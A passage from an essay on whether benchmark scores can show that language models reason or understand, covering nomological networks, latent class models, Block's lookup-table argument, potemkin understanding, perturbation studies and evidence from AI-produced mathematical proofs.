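It still wouldn't validate a benchmark that compares fifty models. For that, researchers would have to find a comparable mechanism in the others and show that some models score higher because their mechanism works better. If some models solved the same problems by a different mechanism, reasoning would be a locally heterogeneous construct, and equal scores could have different causes. So interpretability could supply the causal evidence, but only if researchers compare models as well as study them individually. Freiesleben's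 objection depends on the current state of the research, so it may not last.

### Reasoning in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

To show how the network account would work, Freiesleben uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism or planning a search. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top level is *g*, which accounts for the correlations between the broad capabilities.

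A developer would start with this network and write a benchmark for each task before trying to measure reasoning. An item for sequence continuation might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the only correct answer. The items should represent the whole task, the language models shouldn't have seen them in training, and scores from two independent benchmarks of the same task should agree. The score for reasoning is then a weighted average of the scores on the reasoning tasks.

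Next, the developer compares that score with others across a leaderboard. In Freiesleben's simplified example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results match these predictions, the benchmark measures reasoning *relative to that network*. If they don't, the developer has to change the benchmarks or the network, and changing the network changes what "reasoning" means. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would conflict with the predicted correlation. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because developers have only begun to validate them carefully.

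Freiesleben acknowledges that CHC is a theory of people and that reasoning may have a different place among the abilities of language models. The reason to start with CHC anyway is that people will interpret the word "reasoning" as they do for one another, so its technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. This is a sensible reason to borrow the definition, but the correlations between reasoning and other abilities have to be tested again in language models. Psychologists often haven't tested such correlations even in people. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

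The scoring is also in tension with the factor analyses behind CHC. They treat reasoning as a source of performance on the tasks, but a weighted average of task scores is only a composite. Freiesleben avoids committing to real capabilities partly by using composites, but a high reasoning score then only summarises a language model's success on sequences and syllogisms.

### Whether a network can pick out one attribute

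The argument for networks is that they give a construct meaning without requiring it to exist. Borsboom thinks psychological networks are too loose to do this. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit the description.

Freiesleben's simplified example has this problem. If working memory is also unrelated to emotional intelligence, we can swap the labels "reasoning" and "working memory" and every stated relation between the capabilities will still be true. Only the tasks attached to each label distinguish them. Freiesleben cites the Kyllonen and Christal paper for the positive correlation, and its title raises the possibility that both labels name a single ability.

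Freiesleben replies that the problem is thin networks rather than the method itself. AI researchers can easily give the same language models hundreds of tests, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens. Extra tests help, but only when rival attributes would produce different results. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so predicting that reasoning will correlate positively with some other ability rules out very little. Predicting the strength of each correlation would rule out more.

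More correlations also can't separate attributes that always vary together. If thunder and lightning were perfectly correlated, recording more storms wouldn't show that a microphone responds to thunder and not lightning. Wrapping the microphone in a blanket would, because its readings would fall while the lightning stayed as bright. Cronbach and Meehl allow such experiments in a network, including studies of coaching and the effects of brain operations. This makes their account stronger than one that relies on correlations alone, and brings it closer to the causal account.

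Freiesleben also replies to Borsboom that real causes produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is necessary for validity even if it isn't sufficient. That is true only when the things being measured differ. In Borsboom's example, a ruler correctly measures rods that are all the same length, but its readings don't correlate with length because length doesn't vary. Likewise, if the leading language models were equally good at reasoning, a valid reasoning benchmark could show none of the correlations that the network predicts.

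### Combining the accounts

Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary, with a nomological network providing the theory, inferential arguments covering practical uses, and a causal interpretation added where possible. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) combines the inferential and network accounts. According to Freiesleben, its framework for validating benchmarks is mainly inferential but includes nomological networks to give complex constructs a theory.

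This combination suits a developer who has to explain both what a score means and how a buyer can use it. It doesn't settle the disagreement over a benchmark whose scores depend on exposure to worked solutions, when that exposure happens to rise with reasoning ability. The correlations would fit the network, and a buyer could safely use the scores to rank the models tested so far. But if a developer then removed the worked solutions from a new model's training data, its score would fall even if it reasoned as well as the others. The buyer could have learned of this problem beforehand only from an experiment that changed exposure and reasoning separately.

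## From a high score to the claim that a model reasons or understands

A developer that reports a high score on a reasoning benchmark and concludes that its language model reasons has left out most of the argument. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. The score is high, and would be about as high on another set of similar items.
2. Differences between language models' scores mainly reflect one latent variable.
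3. The benchmark works the same way for this language model as for the others that give its scores their meaning.
4. The latent variable is the construct that the developer defined.
5. The construct captures what people mean by "reasoning".
6. The language model has enough of the construct for the word to apply.

The argument for "understands" has the same form.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Commonest way it fails |
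|---|---|---|
| 1. High score | Many items, repeated runs, a corrected answer key | Too few items, or a faulty key |
| 2. One latent variable | A good one-factor fit among independently trained models; gains in the expected proportions after training | A format, grader or leak that several tests share |
| 3. Same relation | Invariance checks that include new items | This model trained on the items and others did not |
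| 4. Defined construct | Weaker correlations with tests of other constructs; training that changes only this one | The variable is size, general ability or exposure |
| 5. Concept | Reasons for the definition that users of the word accept | The definition covers right answers, but readers have a process in mind |
| 6. Enough | A standard that someone set and defended beforehand | The developer treats beating rivals as the standard |

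The argument can be weak even when every premise is likely. If each of the six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If a premise is false, the language model may still reason, but the score is no longer good evidence that it does.

Premise 2 is about differences between models, while premise 6 is about the level a model reaches. If a group of language models all reasoned well, their scores might barely differ, and they would then provide no evidence for premise 2.

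### How much is enough

The scale of η has no natural zero, and the factor equation doesn't mark a point where reasoning begins. A percentage score doesn't mark one either, because adding harder items lowers the score without changing the language model. Someone has to set the standard. They could use the scores of competent people, which requires the test to work the same way for people and language models. They could ask experts to agree on a pass mark, as examination boards do. Or they could follow Zhou and colleagues and describe the demands of a task, then find the level of demand at which the language model succeeds half the time.

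Saying that a language model succeeds on an item requires a standard for how often it must get the item right. On an item with a discrimination of 1.5, a model needs about 1.5 more units of ability to succeed 90 per cent of the time than to succeed half the time. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how much the standard can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the paper's 100 research-level mathematics questions 20 times each and solved 44 at least once, but only 15 per cent of the 2,000 runs were correct. On those 44 questions, it was right about a third of the time. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was getting 91 of the 100 right in a single run, so the choice of standard matters much less for that system.

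The claim that a model reasons can be meaningful even without a sharp threshold for reasoning. No exact height makes a person tall, but someone two metres tall clearly is. If reasoning is a matter of degree, it will have clear cases too, and only the cases in between will depend on where someone sets the threshold.

Many people, though, think of understanding as something a system either has or lacks. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses "intelligent" in this way, to mean roughly that something has thought or reason, and not that it has more than something else. This claim needs a different measurement model, a latent class model, in which the hidden variable is membership of a group:

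P(answers) = π × P(answers | understands) + (1 − π) × P(answers | does not)

Here π is the share of language models that understand the concept. Suppose that half of them do, and that five questions test it. Suppose also that those that understand it get each question right 90 per cent of the time, and the others 20 per cent. A language model with two right answers then has a 4 per cent chance of understanding the concept. The chance is 59 per cent with three right answers and 98 per cent with four. A class model therefore provides a dividing line between language models that understand and those that don't, which a continuous scale does not.

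It is hard to show that the classes exist. In this example every pair of questions correlates at 0.49, so a one-factor model with loadings of 0.7 fits the correlations perfectly, just as it did for the three leaked benchmarks. The distribution of scores does differ, since about 6 per cent of language models would get exactly three questions right if there were two classes, compared with about 12 per cent if a normally distributed ability produced the same correlations. Among 50 independent language models, that is about three compared with six. Even finding two clear groups wouldn't show that one of them understands, because one group might have trained on the questions.

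### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's best-known argument concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He imagines programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this search at every turn, matching the whole conversation so far. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass the test.

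A measurement model can't distinguish Aunt Bertha from a machine that copies her answers to a reasoning test, mistakes included. The two have identical rows in the table of results, so they get the same estimate of η and pass or fail the same checks.

Suppose that a hundred teams build such machines, and some of the teams reason better than others. The machines' scores could fit a one-factor model very well. The factor would be reasoning, and differences in reasoning would cause the differences in scores. Premise 4 would still fail, because the reasoning would belong to the programmers and not to the machines being tested. Block makes a similar point with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of Jones's ability at chess.

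The obvious objection is that the machine could never exist. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a *definition* of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. This is a good reply to someone who defends that definition, but it is weaker against someone who treats good answers as *evidence* of intelligence, since evidence only has to rule out alternatives that might actually occur.

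The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, turns this into a calculation. Suppose a machine counts as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A tester picks k conversations at random and passes the machine if it does well in three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity will pass is then below

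e^(−k/16)

For 1,000 conversations this is less than 1 in 10²⁷. Shieber chose the half and the three quarters as examples, and other values would change only the number of conversations needed.

A machine that relies on memory needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates the information capacity of the universe at about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously raises this to 10²⁰⁰. At roughly one bit per character of English, a memorising machine would exceed even the higher figure after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. A later blog post about his work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), lowers the limit to a few seconds.

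This argument does not rule out memorized answers on a fixed benchmark. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, so a list of the correct answers, in order, fits in about 5 kilobytes. Shieber's tester draws conversations at random from a set too large for any machine to store, whereas a benchmark's developers publish one small sample and use it for years.

The calculation also has the limit that it rules out only memorisation. Block describes another machine that predicts a person's replies by computing the path of every particle in their body, which doesn't need the lookup table's rapidly growing storage. He thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, but that is much less obvious than it is for the lookup table, because the simulation would contain something corresponding to every step of the person's thinking.

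### Potemkin understanding

A short exam can show that a student understands a concept, although it covers a tiny fraction of possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and argues that the explanation may not extend to language models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

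They formally define an interpretation, f, as a rule that sorts all relevant examples into correct and incorrect ones, and f* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. If a language model can misinterpret a concept in ways that no person does, it may answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. They say that a keystone is valid for language models if the models have the same set of possible interpretations as people. It would also be valid under the weaker condition that the models make no kinds of mistake that people don't.

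To look for such cases, they gave seven language models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined to classify, produce and edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

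After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of both the generation and the editing tasks. The reported rate for classification is 0.55, but the researchers doubled this figure so that guessing would score 1, and the models answered wrongly about 27.5 per cent of the time. When the models judged examples they had produced themselves, their incoherence score was 0.22 on the same doubled scale, which means they contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases.

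Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that a definition alone isn't a convincing keystone, because a student can recite the quadratic formula without knowing how to use it. When they also required some correct classifications, the models did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the tasks too. They answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but scores from people would be much better evidence, because plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and fail to notice it in a stranger's story.

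A more basic difficulty is that their formal definition has no error term. An interpretation counts as wrong if it differs from f* on a single example, so by this definition a poet who miscounts syllables once doesn't understand haikus. In the latent class example, language models that understood still got one question in ten wrong. A study that allowed for slips would have to show that failures follow a pattern, or happen more often than slips would explain.

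This matters for the researchers' other procedure, in which a language model writes new questions, answers them and then grades the answers. They obtained a rate of 0.62, again doubled, and call it a lower bound on potemkin understanding. A disagreement shows that a mistake occurred, but the mistake could be a careless grade or an ambiguous question.

All the systems they tested are now old, so we shouldn't apply the percentages to current ones, but related failures have continued. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that language models can recognise when a term is used in the wrong context but can't reliably judge definitions, sometimes rejecting correct ones and missing gaps in incomplete ones. In the chemistry and medical exams discussed in the section on people and models, the two groups also made different errors.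 Premise 3 therefore needs evidence about *how* a language model fails, and a high score can't provide much of that because it leaves few failures to examine.

### Changing the questions

If a language model has memorised answers, its accuracy should fall when the questions are changed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested this with variations of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), changing only the numbers could reduce accuracy significantly, and adding irrelevant information reduced it by up to 65 per cent in some models. Many people took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

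The same source gives results for more recent models, all of which have since had successors:

| Model | Problems with new names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 78.2% | 56.3% |

GPT-5.4's score fell very little, so the 2024 result did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. The other rows are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored ten points higher with the added clause, which should have made the problems harder. Something other than reasoning probably affected these scores, perhaps the format of the models' answers.

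Paraphrases and changes of format now have little effect on the stronger models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Harder problems and subtler changes can still lower accuracy. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives cases in which frontier models did worse on olympiad problems after changes such as new variable names or a plausible but irrelevant detail. Its organisers published these cases as examples of drops, so the cases don't show how common drops are.

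The most careful recent test uses text instead of arithmetic. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent, so that parts still added up to totals and events stayed in order.

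Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best of the nine models, answered 95.67 per cent of the questions correctly with the real texts and 92.30 per cent with the invented ones. Its share of wrong answers therefore rose from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the changed details, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

So familiarity helps, but direct recall explains little of the performance. A model that relied on remembered facts would often give the original answer to the altered question, but when the models got one of these reasoning questions wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time.

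Weaker reasoning also can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell even on questions that only required the models to find a fact stated in the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 8.0 points on reasoning questions and 7.8 on fact-finding questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 and 3.1. Unfamiliar names may make a text harder to follow for people as well as for language models, and without human scores on the same texts it is hard to say whether the effect is unusual.

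Testing a model on altered questions is a good way to rule out the possibility that it is recalling stored answers. If scores stay about the same, premise 4 becomes more likely. If they fall, the cause could be memorisation, difficulty with unfamiliar material or a flaw in the new questions. A small drop isn't enough by itself to support premise 4, since a weak model can do about equally badly on both versions.

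### Evidence about the process

Someone who defines reasoning as a kind of process will want to know how a language model reached its answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it as a search in which each step depends on the results so far:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, each s is an intermediate state, and the search stops when a state meets the goal. The next step and the number of steps both depend on what the search has found so far. A fixed three-step procedure wouldn't qualify, even if it gave the right answer.

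Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a text almost exactly, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. They give examples of benchmark questions for each, but point out that a language model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason to solve the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by habit. If so, whether a question requires reasoning depends on what the model has already seen, and a developer can't establish premise 4 just by inspecting the items.

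They recommend grading the steps that language models write out on the way to an answer. The steps should be valid, meaning each follows from what came before, and faithful, meaning they reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a written trace may not show all of a model's computation, so validity is easier to check than faithfulness.

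Grading the steps is also a measurement and has its own errors. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied a failure in which a language model identifies an essential part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 2,316 answers from twelve models in eleven languages, and this failure at first seemed the most common kind in every model.

But half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one kind of failure, and the software recorded only the first it checked for. Changing the order of the checks moved this failure's share from 26 to 76 per cent. Native speakers then graded a sample of the answers. The table gives the agreement between graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

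| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First human and AI grader, on whether the answer was right | 0.93 |
| First human and AI grader, on whether this failure occurred | 0.09 |
| Two humans, on whether this failure occurred | 0.66 |
| Second human and the same AI grader with the humans' instructions | 0.64 |

The last row shows that people could apply the category fairly consistently, so it wasn't too vague to use, and that the same AI model could apply it nearly as well as they did. The low agreement came mostly from the original instructions, which had a broader definition and a different example. The two people worked from the same definition and example, so their agreement might be lower if the instructions left more to their judgement.

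Some of the supposed reasoning failures were faults in the questions. One problem asked what percentage of a group of puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out that most of the puppies had spots, which changed the correct answer from 89 to 11 per cent. On 32 answers to the two faulty problems, the AI grader reported the reasoning failure 27 times, while the two rounds of human graders reported it 4 and 8 times.

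Evidence from inside a language model doesn't require trusting the steps it writes out, but using such evidence to validate a benchmark means comparing internal structure across many models. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* does this for psychological questionnaires. Across 14 models, those with a stronger internal pattern matching the relations between scales tended to exaggerate those relations more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the study did not test reasoning. But the design would suit a reasoning benchmark, especially if researchers also altered the internal pattern and measured how scores changed.

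### A new theorem as an indicator

Mathematical research can provide evidence that benchmarks can't. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Nobody had solved the conjecture before, so the model can't have relied on a leaked answer.

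Proofs also narrow the gap between defining reasoning as reaching correct answers and defining it as reaching them by valid steps. A system can get the right number on an ordinary benchmark through invalid steps, but a proof consists of its steps, so accepting the proof means accepting them. Those steps may still differ from the ones the model used to find the proof, just as a mathematician's published argument leaves out the false starts.

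The ideas in a new proof can come from elsewhere. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the proof hadn't credited. The dispute was sharper after OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether the company had pursued a direction it learned of from his work with a colleague.

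Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't refute claims of reasoning while companies keep training data and transcripts closed. That secrecy makes it seriously difficult to trace where a particular idea came from, but the argument is too strong as a general claim. Someone who says that a language model can reason predicts that it will succeed on new problems, and outsiders can see when it fails. Combining known ideas to solve an open problem would also count as reasoning under most definitions, whether or not the ideas were properly credited.

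One theorem can't replace a measurement model. Estimating a loading requires scores from many systems, and here there is only one success on one task. A researcher who doesn't know how hard the problem was for language models, or how many attempts failed, can't estimate η from that success.

Many attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the fluid problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed 63 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real agents may share results, but it shows that the successful "test-taker" may be a large organised system rather than a single run of a language model. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new proof would be remarkable, since random text has practically no chance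 of containing one.

A claim that a model reasons well across many fields needs support from more than one result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results in fields that include group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography. These results make it implausible that the models rely on only one narrow technique. But OpenAI chose them from its successes, so they don't show how often the models succeed. They also provide little evidence about reasoning in law or medicine.

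A set of problems fixed in advance is better for that purpose. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes attempts at ten research problems from February 2026. Based on expert feedback, OpenAI believed that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. Ten problems is a small sample, but the failures are counted along with the successes. An ideal test would combine a fixed set of problems with the repeated runs of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* and draw the problems from several unrelated subjects.

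### Could a score settle the question?

People who regard whether a model reasons as an empirical question can define reasoning and set a standard for it before testing. They might say that a language model reasons if it solves at least 90 per cent of newly written multi-step problems in five unrelated subjects, at the first attempt and with the necessary facts supplied, and if its score drops by no more than two points when the names and numbers change. A model could fail any of these conditions. If it meets them all, it reasons in the stated sense, and the remaining disagreement is about whether that definition is a good one.

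They can add that we judge one another in much the same way, since we say that a colleague understands contract law without examining the colleague's brain. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that if a Martian or a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowledge of meaning as justifiably as we credit a human. Anyone who wants stricter rules for machines needs a reason. One reason is that a machine might use a lookup table, but by Shieber's calculation no real machine could handle an open-ended supply of new problems that way.

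The opposing case is that scores record what a system produced, while "reasoning", as many people use the word, describes how the system produced it. More than one process can produce any finite set of answers. With people we can usually infer the process, because we know a lot about how people think and where they go wrong. We know much less about language models, and Mancoridis and colleagues give reason to doubt that a few good answers from a model are evidence of the same process as they would be from a person. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that answers could mislead us because human reasoning has left patterns in the training text, so a purely statistical process can produce results that look like inference.

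*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) collects related arguments. Emily Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against inferring understanding from fluent language. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call current systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success on a task for human-like thought. Other critics hold that reasoning depends on having a body and a social life, and a high score doesn't show that a model has either.

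This second case is convincing for understanding as conscious grasp, where more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. It is weaker for reasoning as a process. A score alone can't identify the process, but scores from an experiment can be evidence for one explanation over another, especially when researchers change a mechanism inside the model and predict which answers will go wrong. Someone who doubts that a language model reasons could say in advance what result would change their mind. If no result would, the disagreement is about premise 5, and better measurement won't resolve it.
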